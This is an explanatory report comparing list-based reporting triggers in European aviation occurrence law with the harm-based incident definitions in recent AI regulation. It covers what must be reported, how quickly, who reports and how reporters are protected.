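# Lists of reportable events versus general harm definitions in aviation and AI incident reporting

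## Two ways to say what must be reported

Incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a regulator, about events that harmed people or could have harmed them. Airlines, hospitals, railways and building sites have done it for decades, often because the law requires it, and the European Union, California and New York have recently extended the duty to companies that develop AI. Any such law needs a reporting trigger, which is the wording that determines which events people must report. European aviation law has long lists of specific reportable events, such as a rejected take-off or a stall warning, while most AI rules define an incident by the harm it causes.

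### What reports are for

Under British workplace law, a single report can serve as a warning about a dangerous site, the start of enforcement and material for learning. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) require employers and others in charge of work premises to tell a regulator about deaths, certain injuries and diseases, and certain events that could have hurt someone. The main regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026), staff assess the risk when a report arrives and pass the case to the right authority. Inspectors can then give advice, serve an enforcement notice or start a prosecution, and HSE's analysts pool the reports to look for new and growing risks.

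Accountability and learning interfere with each other as purposes of reporting. A manager who expects a fine has a reason not to report an event, and nobody learns from an event that goes unreported. *To Err Is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 2000), an influential American study of medical error, sorts reporting systems by their main purpose. Mandatory systems, in which the law requires reports, aim mostly at accountability. They usually cover errors that caused death or serious injury, and the authority can investigate and impose penalties. Voluntary systems aim to find weak points before anyone gets hurt. People choose to report, normally in confidence and without penalty, and mostly about errors that did little or no harm. The Institute recommended having both systems and running them separately. It wanted the mandatory one kept narrow, because reports cost money to make and are useless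 unless someone has the resources to analyse them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American safety-critical industries and reached a similar view, finding that systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare in practice.

Voluntary reporting depends on goodwill, which is sometimes lacking. Wei and Heim describe how the US Federal Railroad Administration copied a well-regarded aviation scheme for confidential reports of close calls, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. An authority that needs a complete picture therefore has some reason to make reporting mandatory. It can include events in which nobody was hurt, as RIDDOR already requires employers to report some of these. The hospital pattern, in which reporting is mandatory for serious harm and voluntary for everything else, is common, but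 authorities can choose a different one.

When reporting is mandatory, the trigger determines which events the authority can count on hearing about. In April 2012 the British government raised the threshold at which employers had to report an injury, from more than three days off normal duties to more than seven. The government's press release, *Bringing back common sense to health and safety*, predicted about 30,000 fewer reports a year, a drop of around 30%. One of its examples was a chef who cut a hand while slicing an onion and needed four days to heal. Such injuries presumably continued at the same rate, and employers still had to record them, but the regulator no longer received the reports. HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* therefore advises care when comparing one year with another.

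Loose wording can do more damage than a higher threshold. Some American states required companies to give notice of data breaches but exempted encrypted data, so companies left out breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this gap, which suggests that the trigger affected firms' behavior beyond reporting. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition of an AI incident influences monitoring and investigation as well as reporting.

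### From hazard to accident

A loose stair tread in an office is a hazard, a condition that could cause harm. If it shifts under a woman's foot but she keeps her balance, that is a precursor, an event that is usually harmless in itself but of a kind that tends to come before accidents. If a colleague starts to fall on the same step and grabs the handrail just in time, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If someone falls and breaks a wrist, that is an accident. The word "incident" covers both near misses and accidents.

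The boundaries between these categories are less clear than in the staircase example. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for an American workshop on accident precursors, describes a near miss as a sequence of events that would have produced an accident with one more event. On that view, a near miss is a particularly severe precursor. The workshop's main report, the Academy's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), defines precursors more broadly to include conditions as well as events, so the loose tread itself might count as one.

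"Incident" is more confusing because different fields define it differently. Wei and Heim use it for near misses and events that did harm, but not for hazards. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) includes hazards as well. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm, so a near miss doesn't count. Aviation also uses the term "serious incident", but with a different meaning. Wei and Heim's definition is the most useful for comparing laws.

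Much depends on whether a reporting trigger covers hazards and near misses or only actual harm, because most incidents hurt nobody. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Some harmless incidents are still warnings of serious accidents. The National Academy of Engineering cites the Paddington train crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant, both of which followed near misses. It also warns that hindsight makes such signals look much clearer than they did before the accident.

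### Form and subject

A lawmaker can set a reporting trigger at any point on the staircase. Doing so involves two choices that people often treat as one: form (a list or a general test) and subject (an event or a harm). Wei and Heim, for example, mention lists of reportable incident types as one approach, and thresholds based on outcomes, system behaviours or breaches of procedure as another, although a list can also consist of outcomes. Separating form from subject gives four combinations.

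| | The wording refers to an event | The wording refers to a harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A list** | The collapse or overturning of lifting equipment (RIDDOR) | "Specified injuries", such as the amputation of a finger or a broken wrist (RIDDOR) |
| **A general test** | "Any deviation from usual medical care" (the opening words of WHO's definition of an incident) | Any injury that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days (RIDDOR) |

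RIDDOR fills three of the four cells by itself, so one law can use several kinds of wording. Its list of events is the schedule of "dangerous occurrences". HSE's *Dangerous occurrences*, the official guidance on that schedule, says that employers must report the collapse of a substantial part of any scaffold more than five metres high, even if no one was on or under it. People may still disagree about what counts as "substantial", but the height can be measured.

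In the harm column, reporting depends on the injury rather than the event that caused it. HSE's *Types of reportable incidents* lists a work-related fracture as reportable unless it affects only a finger, thumb or toe, whether the worker fell off a ladder or down the office stairs. A sprained ankle that keeps a worker from normal duties for nine days is not a specified injury, but it is reportable under the general test. The man who grabbed the handrail meets neither rule, and the list of dangerous occurrences has no entry for a slipping stair tread, so HSE will not hear about the stairs until someone is injured on them.

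General tests about events are harder to find. WHO's phrase names no particular event and, taken alone, does not require harm, so it is extremely broad. The full definition narrows it to deviations that injure a patient or pose a risk of harm. That definition comes from guidance for health services, not a statute. It also depends on a shared idea of "usual" care, which medicine more or less has but a younger field may lack.

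In this comparison of aviation and AI, a list-based trigger is the kind in the top left cell, which names specific events or behaviours and requires a report whenever one occurs. A general harm test covers any event that leads to harm of a stated type and severity. The whole right-hand column fits that description, including the list of specified injuries, because an amputation is reportable whatever caused it. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, is also harm-based. Although it is set out as a list, its four lettered items are results such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

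A single entry can also mix the two approaches. RIDDOR lists the failure of a diver's life-support equipment, but only where the failure "causes a significant risk of personal injury to a diver". Such wording is a harm condition, which limits a list entry to events that resulted in harm or danger. Some harm conditions, like this one, require only danger. Others require actual injury, so the event alone does not have to be reported. One entry in California's SB 53, for example, is loss of control of an AI model "causing death or bodily injury".

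A scheme can combine the two approaches without tying them together in this way. In the late 1990s the body that accredits American hospitals invited reports of unexpected deaths and major permanent loss of function, and also of certain named events, such as surgery on the wrong patient, even when the outcome was less serious. The Institute of Medicine describes the scheme, which met some resistance from hospitals, mainly over confidentiality and liability.

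### Too many reports and too few

Any trigger can fail in two ways. It can be over-inclusive, requiring reports of events that do not matter, or under-inclusive, failing to require reports of events that do. The UK government considered the old three-day rule over-inclusive because it required a report to the national regulator when, for example, a shop assistant shut a finger in a safe door and took four days off while the swelling went down. HSE gives an example of under-inclusion from a British tunnelling project, where water burst in on a crew working in compressed air and the workers had to decompress in an emergency to escape. No one had to report this, because the injury rules do not cover workers who get out unhurt and the list of dangerous occurrences, which covers mines at some length, has no entry for tunnels.

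Both failings differ from mistakes by the person reporting. HSE says that 7,742 of the reports it received in 2024/25, or 8.2%, did not qualify under the rules. Those reporters had misread the trigger, and the figure does not show whether the trigger itself is too wide. People may also fail to report events that the law covers. Colorado's mandatory hospital scheme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, according to the Institute of Medicine, which considered underreporting a problem for all such programmes, especially early on.

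Correcting one failing tends to introduce the other, as the HSE consultation shows. HSE proposes to add objects falling from buildings under construction or demolition to its list. It expects that a bare entry could produce large numbers of reports, so it would count only falls that could cause serious injury or death. HSE also wants to delete the condition about significant risk from the diving entries, because it is "highly subjective" and employers often use it to avoid reporting. Both changes may well be right, because objects often fall on building sites but life-support failures are uncommon, so an entry with no such condition would bring in far more extra reports for falling objects. HSE estimates, on limited evidence, that all its proposed changes to the list would lead to about 890 extra reports a year, costing businesses and authorities roughly £27,000 in total.

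That is not much money, and for short forms like these the paperwork is probably the smaller part of the problem. The National Academy of Engineering is more concerned about the demands on people's attention. If the threshold is too low, false alarms can overwhelm the people reading the reports, and reporters may come to think the system has little value. If the threshold is too high or the definition too precise, serious events go unreported, particularly those that nobody anticipated. The Academy adds that a precise definition of reportable precursors may be impossible for a new or immature technology. It suggests that even a strict system may need some way to take in unforeseen precursors that look severe. A list can do this with a catch-all entry, a broadly worded item that covers events the list does not name, but someone must then judge, case by case, whether an unlisted event was serious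 enough to report.

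## How Europe's list of reportable aviation events works

European aviation law has both a general description of reportable events and a list of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) sets out who must report, to whom and by when, and describes in broad terms what they must report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the individual events. Both have applied directly in every EU country since 15 November 2015. The sole purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, and the 2014 regulation forbids authorities and employers from using the reports to assign blame.

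### From a broad definition to a duty

Article 2 of the 2014 regulation defines an occurrence as any event related to safety that puts an aircraft, the people in it or anyone else in danger, or that could do so if nobody dealt with it. Suppose a tanker driver pumps the wrong fuel into an aircraft and the captain notices before starting the engines. This is an occurrence because people would have been in danger if the aircraft had taken off. The definition also covers accidents.

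Article 4 makes reporting mandatory only for occurrences that "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety" and that belong to one of four categories: the operation of aircraft; their technical condition, maintenance and repair; air navigation services, such as air traffic control; and airports and ground services. The article gives examples of each, but most are broad, such as "fuel-related occurrences". A captain relying on the article alone would have to decide whether a fuelling mistake caught in time had posed a significant risk, and two captains could easily disagree. To make such events easier to identify, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to draw up a list, with a simplified version for less complex aircraft.

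### Who has to report, and how fast

The duty to report starts with individuals, whereas RIDDOR places it on employers and others in charge of premises. Article 4 names seven groups, beginning with the pilot in command. If that pilot can't report, the duty passes to the next crew member in the chain of command. The other groups are people who design, build, maintain or modify aircraft; people who certify that an aircraft is fit to fly; air traffic controllers and similar staff; airport safety staff; technicians who look after navigation facilities; and ground handlers, who fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft. Flight attendants may report an event, such as the aircraft running off the runway, but normally don't have to.

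Commission staff explained the rules in official guidance, with support from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022) dates that guidance to December 2015. Britain kept the regime when it left the EU, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Occurrence Reporting* (2021) includes the guidance, adapted to UK law. The guidance limits the duty to report to people directly involved in the event. A pilot who overhears another crew's trouble on the radio does not have to report it. If an event involves people from several organisations, each of them must report it, but two ground handlers from one company who find debris on a taxiway together need to send only one report.

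An individual has 72 hours to report an event after becoming aware of it, barring exceptional circumstances. The report normally goes to the employer, which then has another 72 hours to pass it to the national authority, or to EASA if EASA certified the company. National governments can't shorten these periods. Someone who distrusts the employer's reporting system may report directly to the authority.

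Many airlines search recorded flight data for anomalies. Under the guidance, this monitoring falls outside the regulation because the duty to report is on people, not data systems. But if a pilot learns from the monitoring about a listed event that went unnoticed in flight, the pilot has 72 hours from then to report it.

### The annexes

The Commission divided its 2015 list into five annexes by area of work, so that people need to check only the part that concerns them.

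| Annex | Subject | Who must report from it | Numbered entries in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Flying complex motor-powered aircraft, a legal class that includes airliners | The pilot in command | 73 |
| II | Manufacturing, design and maintenance | Staff in each of those fields, including people who certify aircraft | 20 |
| III | Air navigation services | Controllers, flight information officers and navigation technicians | 28 |
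| IV | Airports and ground handling | Airport safety managers and ground handlers, from separate sections | 50 |
| V | Simpler powered aircraft, gliders, balloons and airships | The pilot in command | 59 |

That makes 230 entries, counting the manufacturing and design sections as one each, but far fewer distinct events. Bird strikes, for example, appear in four of the five annexes, because a pilot, a controller and an airport safety manager might each know about one.

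The manufacturing and design sections of Annex II are hardly lists. The design section is a single sentence about "any failure, malfunction, defect or other occurrence related to a product, part, or appliance" that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition. This is a general test, but it requires only possible danger, not harm. The Commission gives no reason for the difference. One plausible explanation is that designers deal with faults nobody could have named in advance and, unlike a captain on a runway, have the time and knowledge to assess them. The deadline also differs. According to the UK CAA, a designer's 72 hours start when someone identifies the possible unsafe condition, which may be well after the event.

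Annex V is the simplified list that Article 4 called for, and private pilots have less to report under it. An airline captain must report every bird strike, while the pilot of a small plane must report one only if it damaged the aircraft or disabled an essential service. Private pilots must report a near collision only if it required an emergency manoeuvre. The 2015 text also omits several entries from Annex I, including stall warnings and rejected take-offs. The European Parliament and Council justified the lighter requirements by the very different risks of the two kinds of flying. So even within aviation, whether a harmless event must be reported depends on who might have been hurt if it had gone worse.

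In July 2026 the European Commission replaced all five annexes and added a sixth, for drones. It explained the change in the amendment itself, whose Polish text is titled *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1821* (2026). The 2014 regulation had covered drones from the start, but for more than ten years drone operators had only a general duty to report and no list written for them. A Commission evaluation in 2020 found a need for clarity about which drone occurrences people had to report, and by 2026 the Commission considered that it had enough operating experience to provide it. The new annex leaves out low-risk operations, meaning those with drones that need neither a certificate nor a design declaration.

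### Kinds of entry

Many entries in Annex I name an event without further conditions, such as "Any rejected take-off" (one the crew abandon), "Hard landing", "Volcanic ash encounter" and "Discovery of a stowaway". This wording isn't always precise. For example, the annex doesn't specify how hard a landing must be. Only the entry on straying from the intended track has a numerical threshold, which is 10 nautical miles or twice the permitted navigation error, whichever is shorter.

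Some entries apply when a protective system activates. One reads "Activation of any flight envelope protection, including stall warning". A stall is a loss of lift that can make an aircraft drop, and flight envelope protections warn the pilot or intervene before the aircraft reaches that point. Another entry covers the resolution advisory of an airborne collision avoidance system, which tells the crew how to keep clear of another aircraft, such as by climbing or descending. The equipment's designers have already chosen the threshold for danger, so the crew only have to notice that the system activated and don't have to work out how close they came to a stall or a collision.

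The entry on ground-collision warnings includes the word "genuine", presumably to exclude false alarms, but the entries on stall warnings and collision advisories do not. In a related group of entries, the crew's own emergency measures trigger a report. Captains must report any use of the crew oxygen system and any event that leads to an emergency call, even if the measure later proves unnecessary.

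Other entries have a harm condition. Nearly all of these require that the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft, its occupants or someone else. Misunderstood radio messages and contaminated cabin air, for example, are reportable only on that condition. It is much weaker than the condition in California's SB 53, because even possible danger is enough.

The main catch-all entry covers "any occurrence where the human performance has directly contributed to" an accident or a serious incident, or could have done so. In aviation, a serious incident is roughly an event that came close to being an accident. The same entry appears with small variations in the lists for maintenance staff, controllers, airports and ground handlers. It doesn't specify any particular mistake, so the person reporting has to imagine what the mistake might have led to.

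The 2026 amendment adds a broad entry, "Abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident". The European Commission deliberately kept it general and gave only a few examples, such as malware infections. Papageorgiou (2026), in *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*, an article on EASA's community site, stresses that a cybersecurity event is reportable under this entry only if it makes a system behave abnormally in a way that may affect safety. The Commission thus used a broad category instead of a detailed list to cover a field where particular failures are hard to foresee.

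### How many entries require danger

In the 2015 text of Annex I, nine of the 73 entries, or about 12%, contain the "endangered" wording. The count is the same in the consolidated version of January 2022, because the amendment behind it, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/3* (2022), only corrected a mistake in the Bulgarian, Estonian and Slovenian translations of Annex II. In the version in force since 17 August 2026, Annex I has 75 entries, nine of which contain the wording. The total will fall to 74 in 2028, when bomb threats and hijackings move to a separate reporting system for security events.

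The count of nine slightly understates how many entries include a harm condition. Three weather entries in the 2015 text, on lightning, hail and icing, are worded differently but also require a consequence, such as aircraft damage or a system malfunction. Including them raises the share to 12 of 73, about one in six. A few other entries are borderline. For example, severe turbulence is reportable regardless of its consequences, while milder turbulence is reportable if it injures someone or the aircraft needs a special check afterwards.

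The nine events are:

- wrong data in navigation or performance equipment
- jet blast or propeller wash
- misreading the automation or the cockpit displays
- leaking fluids
- misunderstood radio messages
- intentional departures from an air traffic control instruction
- contaminated air
- failed emergency equipment
- significant wind shear or thunderstorms

Several of these events must be common and usually trivial. Pilots mishear radio calls and correct them seconds later, and an entry without the condition would require a report each time. HSE's proposal on falling objects follows the same reasoning. But this can't fully explain the condition, because failures of emergency equipment are presumably rare and still have it.

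The simpler and newer parts of aviation have more such wording. In the 2015 text of Annex V, 11 of the 59 entries (19%) contain it. *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (Unmanned Airspace, 2026) lists 78 entries for drones, and 18 of them (23%) contain it. Wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft, is listed without a danger condition for airliners but with one for drones. Much of the difference may be because many faults in a drone with nobody on board endanger no one. The drone list still includes "Any rejected take-off" without a condition.

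### The headings do not limit the entries

Annex I groups its entries under the activities in which they usually happen, such as "Take-off and landing" or "Flight preparation". According to the annex's opening remark, these headings are there for convenience, and an event is still reportable if it happens at another time. Contaminated fuel, for example, is listed under "Aircraft preparation", but a crew might discover it only when an engine begins to run roughly in the air.

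Literally, the remark means only that the headings don't forbid such a report. The UK CAA guidance, however, treats the report as mandatory, because a captain must report every event in Annex I whatever the circumstances.

Listing an event in one annex does not oblige people covered by another annex to report it. Fuel dumping, in which a crew releases fuel to make the aircraft lighter, is in the controllers' annex but not in the airline captain's. The captain therefore does not have to report the dumping itself, though the emergency that led to it will often be reportable under another entry.

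### Where the reporter still has to judge

Article 4 does not make clear whether a listed event must be reported if it posed no significant risk. The duty to report applies to occurrences that may represent a significant risk, and the list is something "to be referred to when reporting". A captain who stopped a take-off at walking pace could argue that the list only helps to classify events, and that no report was due because this one posed no significant risk. On that reading, every entry would cover only events that may represent a significant risk, and the list would require far fewer reports than it seems to.

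This reading conflicts with the official guidance. Mandatory reports cover the occurrences on the list because lawmakers have already judged that these may represent a significant risk. For what the UK CAA version calls "factual events easily identifiable", the duty to report applies as soon as the event happens and the person knows of it, with no further judgement of risk. A court could in principle take a different view, since guidance is not legislation. But the Commission's staff wrote the guidance to explain what the lawmakers intended, and its interpretation fits the purpose of having a list.

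For entries with the "endangered" wording, by contrast, the reporter has to assess whether the event put anyone at risk or might have. A pilot who honestly concludes that it did not and files nothing has not broken the law. According to the guidance, this makes compliance harder to check, especially if a colleague considered the same event dangerous and reported it voluntarily. The guidance partly compensates with a rule that anyone who suspects an event is reportable but isn't certain should report it.

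An event can also be dangerous without being on the list. Suppose a galley trolley breaks loose during the climb, rolls down the aisle and narrowly misses a passenger. No entry in Annex I clearly covers this. If a flight attendant forgot to latch the trolley, the captain may have to report it under the catch-all for human performance, since the mistake could have contributed to a serious injury. If the latch broke, the captain probably has no duty to report, although the manufacturer's staff may have one under the design test if they learn of the failure.

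Voluntary reporting exists for cases like the broken latch. Article 5 requires every organisation covered by the regulation, every EU country and EASA to run a voluntary system. These systems take reports from people outside the seven groups, and reports of unlisted events from people inside them. The guidance strongly encourages both.

Only the first step is voluntary. Once the airline has the trolley report, it must pass the details to the authority if the event may involve an actual or potential safety risk. The deadline is looser, "in a timely manner" instead of 72 hours, and the airline has to judge the risk itself, which it would not have to do for a listed event. National governments may remove the need for this judgement by requiring organisations to forward everything they collect. A separate EU regulation also requires people to notify accident investigators without delay of any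 accident or serious incident in the aviation sense, whether or not the event is on the list.

### A rejected take-off, from cockpit to authority

Seconds into an airliner's take-off run, a display shows that a cargo door is open. The captain stops the take-off and taxis back to the gate, where engineers find the door shut and replace a faulty sensor. No one is injured and nothing is damaged, but the flight leaves two hours late.

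The captain must report this rejected take-off because the entry "Any rejected take-off" has no exception for low speed, a good reason or a safe outcome. The false warning must also be reported, under a separate entry for faulty instruments that give "misleading indications to the crew". One report is enough for both. The duty applies whether or not the aircraft was ever in danger.

The first officer has no duty to report while the captain is able to. The controller who watched the aircraft stop has no duty either, because the controllers' annex does not list rejected take-offs, although it would have required a report if the crew had declared an emergency. The engineer who tested the sensor must decide whether the fault was a significant malfunction of a safety-critical system. If the manufacturer hears of the fault, its design staff must consider whether it may lead to an unsafe condition.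 The same small fault can therefore require a report from one person simply because a listed event occurred, while another person has to apply a much vaguer test.

The captain has until nine o'clock on Thursday to report to the airline. If the airline receives the report then, it has until nine o'clock on Sunday to send the details to the authority. The authority learns of the event within six days if everyone meets the deadlines. The airline may not know by then why the sensor failed, but it doesn't need to know in order to report.

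The airline also analyses the event and classifies its risk, and the authority reviews the classification. If the analysis points to an actual or potential safety risk, the airline must send the authority preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days of the captain's report, and normally the final results within three months. If the airline instead concludes, for example, that one sensor wore out and nothing more needs doing, no follow-up is due, but the authority can still ask to see the analysis.

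The authority stores the report in a national database and copies it to a central European one within 30 days. Analysts there could notice that the same sensor has been producing false warnings in other countries. The person who codes the report for the database takes severity into account. *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines R1018 2015* (2024), from Poland's civil aviation authority (ULC), includes a separate code for take-offs rejected at or above V1, the speed beyond which a crew would normally continue. The list covers both kinds of rejected take-off with the same three-word entry, although stopping from V1 or above is far more dangerous than what this captain did.

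A general harm test would not have required a report at any stage, since the event harmed nobody. If the false warning had appeared before the aircraft left the gate, the list would still have required the captain to report the misleading indication, although there would have been no take-off to reject. If a flying instructor had rejected a take-off in a small training plane for the same reason, the 2015 text of Annex V would not have required a report of the rejected take-off, and the authority would have learned of it only if the instructor chose to report it.

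## Why aviation collects harmless events, and how many it catches

When a captain stops a take-off because of a faulty door sensor, nobody is hurt, but the event is still recorded in two databases. Much of the reasoning for collecting such events appears in the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. ICAO publishes international standards as annexes to the main aviation treaty, and a government that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. *Annex 19* covers safety management, and ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) explains how to apply it.

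### Looking for hazards before accidents

Annex 19 requires airlines, manufacturers and other aviation companies to look for hazards by both reactive and proactive methods. Reactive methods start from an event that has already happened, while proactive ones start from normal operations. A report of a rejected take-off is reactive because it follows an event. ICAO notes in its guidance on human performance that the lessons of one event can help to prevent similar ones, and a harmless event offers those lessons without any deaths.

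Accidents alone would give most authorities little to study. A small country may go many years without a fatal airline crash. In that time its pilots will hit birds, reject take-offs and receive stall warnings, and some of these events will have the same causes as accidents elsewhere. According to the preamble of the EU's 2014 regulation, the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade, but the number could still rise in the coming decades.

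Pooling the reports matters as much as collecting them. An airline that replaces one faulty door sensor has no reason to suspect that the part is defective everywhere, but an authority with reports of the same fault from six airlines might. ICAO says a main purpose of national analysis is to find hazards that no single company could see from its own records. It adds that data that seem unrelated at first may later prove critical. This is a reason not to let each reporter decide what matters, because the captain with the faulty sensor does not know that five other airlines have had the same problem.

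Harmless events are also numerous enough to show a trend. In an invented example from the manual, an organisation begins in 2018 with 100 runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) per million take-offs and landings, and wants to halve that rate by 2022. It meets its target for 2019 but misses the one for 2020. The rate also exceeds a preset warning level in two consecutive periods, a sign to managers that something is getting worse. The comparison is valid only if people report excursions on the same basis every year. If they reported only the ones they considered dangerous, the rate could change because their opinions had changed.

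ICAO advises organisations to limit their data to what supports safety management and to drop measures that are no longer informative. Its argument supports collecting reports of harmless events only when someone can use them, and a long list may well include events whose reports no one can use.

### Every country writes its own list

Annex 19 has long required each state to run a mandatory reporting system "that includes the reporting of incidents" and a voluntary system for what the mandatory one misses. The annex contains no list of reportable events. ICAO adopted a revised version in June 2025, to apply from 26 November 2026. The new text requires states to combine data from their mandatory systems with other safety data and to use categories that match international ones (ICAO, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2025). It appears to drop the separate sentence about setting up a mandatory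 system, but this probably changes little, since Annex 13, on accident investigation, imposes the same duty according to ICAO's guidance.

ICAO added its reporting requirements one subject at a time. The manual dates the first provisions on accident reporting to 1951 and on air traffic incidents to 1970. Dangerous goods followed in 1981, bird and wildlife strikes in 1989, lasers in 2003, fatigue in 2011 and crew incapacitation in flight in 2016. Any list of events reflects the hazards that people knew about when they wrote it.

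National schemes differ in what they cover and who must report. ICAO offers several as models, including the European list. Canada's daily occurrence system is mandatory for air traffic service providers and voluntary for everyone else. In the United States, commercial operators must report specified failures and defects to a system for technical faults, and other aircraft owners can use it voluntarily.

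The wording of individual entries varies too. RASG-MID, a group of Middle Eastern aviation authorities and companies working with ICAO, included an example list in its *Guidance Material for Occurrence Reporting* (2022) for governments in the region to adapt. Parts of it closely resemble the European annexes, but the two lists differ considerably on four common events.

| Event | European list for airliners | Middle East example list |
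|---|---|---|
| Rejected take-off | Any | Named if on a closed, occupied or incorrect runway, or if hazardous and near or above V1 |
| Stall warning | Any | Any, except some false warnings and activations for training or tests |
| Hard landing | Any, with no threshold | A landing that calls for a special inspection |
| Misunderstood radio message | Only if it endangered someone or could have | Any |

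The captain with the faulty door sensor would probably not have to report the rejected take-off under the Middle Eastern wording, although a broad entry on "take-off or landing incidents" leaves some doubt. The same captain would have to report every misheard radio call, including those that a European colleague could leave unreported. Each list therefore covers some events that the other omits. The lists reflect different guesses about which events are worth counting, and anyone comparing totals from two countries has to allow for this.

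Deadlines also differ. The Middle Eastern guidance suggests a full report within 24 hours for accidents and serious incidents, as aviation defines them, and within 15 days for events with no significant effect on safety. Europe gives the individual and the employer 72 hours each for any listed event. The 15-day period gives the reporter more time, but someone must first decide that the event was minor.

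### What mandatory reports tend to miss

ICAO says in the manual that mandatory systems tend to collect more information about technical problems, such as hardware failures, than about human performance. It recommends voluntary reporting partly to fill this gap. Voluntary reports are better at revealing what ICAO calls latent conditions, weaknesses that exist before anything goes wrong, such as a badly designed procedure.

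One reason may be that lists suit events that are easy to name in advance and recognise, such as a failed pump. Fatigue, a confusing checklist or a first officer's reluctance to contradict the captain is much harder to list, because none of them happens at a particular moment. The European catch-all for human performance covers some of this, but only if the reporter recognises that there was a mistake.

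Another reason is that people write less when reporting is mandatory. ICAO warns that mandatory systems may produce reports with "the bare minimum of information". A captain can comply by writing that a door warning appeared at 40 knots and the crew stopped. The captain may leave out that the crew had slept badly, or had seen the same warning the day before and ignored it. ICAO adds that people who expect to suffer for reporting work hard to avoid situations in which they would have to report. This could make flying safer if crews fly approaches more carefully, but crews could also find reasons why an event did not count.

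A longer form would not necessarily help. ICAO notes that each extra question makes reporting more of a burden, which limits how many questions about human factors a standard form can include. Interviews after an event can recover more, particularly about why an action made sense to the person at the time, but they require trained staff, and an authority cannot conduct them after every bird strike.

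Some voluntary reports are emotional, or serve the reporter's interests more than the organisation's. Voluntary reporting also depends on trust. Some systems try to earn it by taking anonymous reports, which rules out follow-up questions. Others keep reports confidential, so that only a designated person knows the reporter's name. ICAO regards a shift from anonymous to confidential reports as a sign that an organisation's safety culture is improving. National voluntary schemes date from 1976 in the United States and 1982 in Britain, and countries have kept them alongside their mandatory systems. A list of reportable events is only one of the ways aviation learns about harmless events, and the least suited to explaining why people did what they did.

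### Judging severity after the report

A reporting system that collects trivial events needs a way to sort them afterwards. Europe uses a common risk classification scheme, which the European Commission adopted in 2020. EASA includes it in its edition of the reporting rules, with a procedure that lets airlines already using either of two older methods convert their scores. Since January 2023, detailed rules have also governed how national authorities review an airline's score, change it if necessary and endorse it.

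The scheme rates an event by what could have happened rather than by its actual outcome. The first part of the score is a letter for the worst accident the event was likely to lead to, based on the type of accident and the number of people who might have died. The second part is a number for how close the event came to that accident. To choose the number, the assessor works out which of the safety barriers that normally prevent such an accident failed and which were left. These barriers include procedures, warning systems and the crew's awareness.

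Suppose a controller's mistake puts two airliners, each with 150 people on board, on course to collide. One crew climbs in response to a collision avoidance alert, and the aircraft pass safely. The worst likely outcome was a mid-air collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X, the highest. The number would place the event near the accident end of the scale, because several barriers had failed and little remained to prevent a collision except a pilot seeing the other aircraft in time.

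The same warning can also sound when nothing has gone wrong. The system may react to how quickly an aircraft is climbing, even though its crew intend to level off safely below another aircraft. The letter might still be X, since a collision between the same two aircraft would be just as deadly. But the controller's plan was sound and the crew were following it, so the number would show a much greater distance from an accident.

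Both captains have to report under the same entry, and neither has to know which of the two events was worse. A broad entry such as "any rejected take-off" is tolerable because the crew only report what happened, and people with more time and information judge how serious it was. Those analysts may disagree about whether a barrier failed or, by luck, was not needed, and a wrong score could give a serious event low priority. But the report still exists, so someone can correct the score when a similar event occurs.

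Aviation doesn't postpone every judgement in this way. Accident investigators need to know at once about what aviation calls serious incidents. To identify them, ICAO suggests asking whether there was a high probability of an accident and whether only providence prevented one. Someone has to answer these questions within hours, often with little information, so there is good reason not to rely on them alone.

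### Why reporters need protection

When an aircraft crashes, the authority will find out whether or not the captain files a report. But if there is a stall warning, perhaps nobody except the two pilots will ever learn of it, even though the flight recorder has a trace. As a list of harmless events grows longer, it depends more on people to report things they could have kept to themselves, including their own mistakes. A penalty for failing to report does little to change this, since the authority would first have to discover the event some other way.

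Article 16 of the 2014 regulation therefore protects staff who write a report or are named in one. Employers may not punish or disadvantage them because of what the report contains. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintended breaches of the law that they know about only because of a report, although national criminal law can override this. No one may use a report against these staff in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, and names stay out of the national database. Each country must also appoint a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks the rules.

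The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a person who shows a severe disregard for an obvious risk and fails profoundly in their professional duty, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A captain who forgets a checklist item and reports the resulting rejected take-off should be protected, but a captain who flew drunk is not. In less clear cases, a pilot can't be sure how an employer or a court will judge their actions, and each company has to adopt internal rules that explain how it will apply the principles. Annex 19 similarly requires a company's safety policy to state which behaviour is unacceptable and when disciplinary action will not apply.

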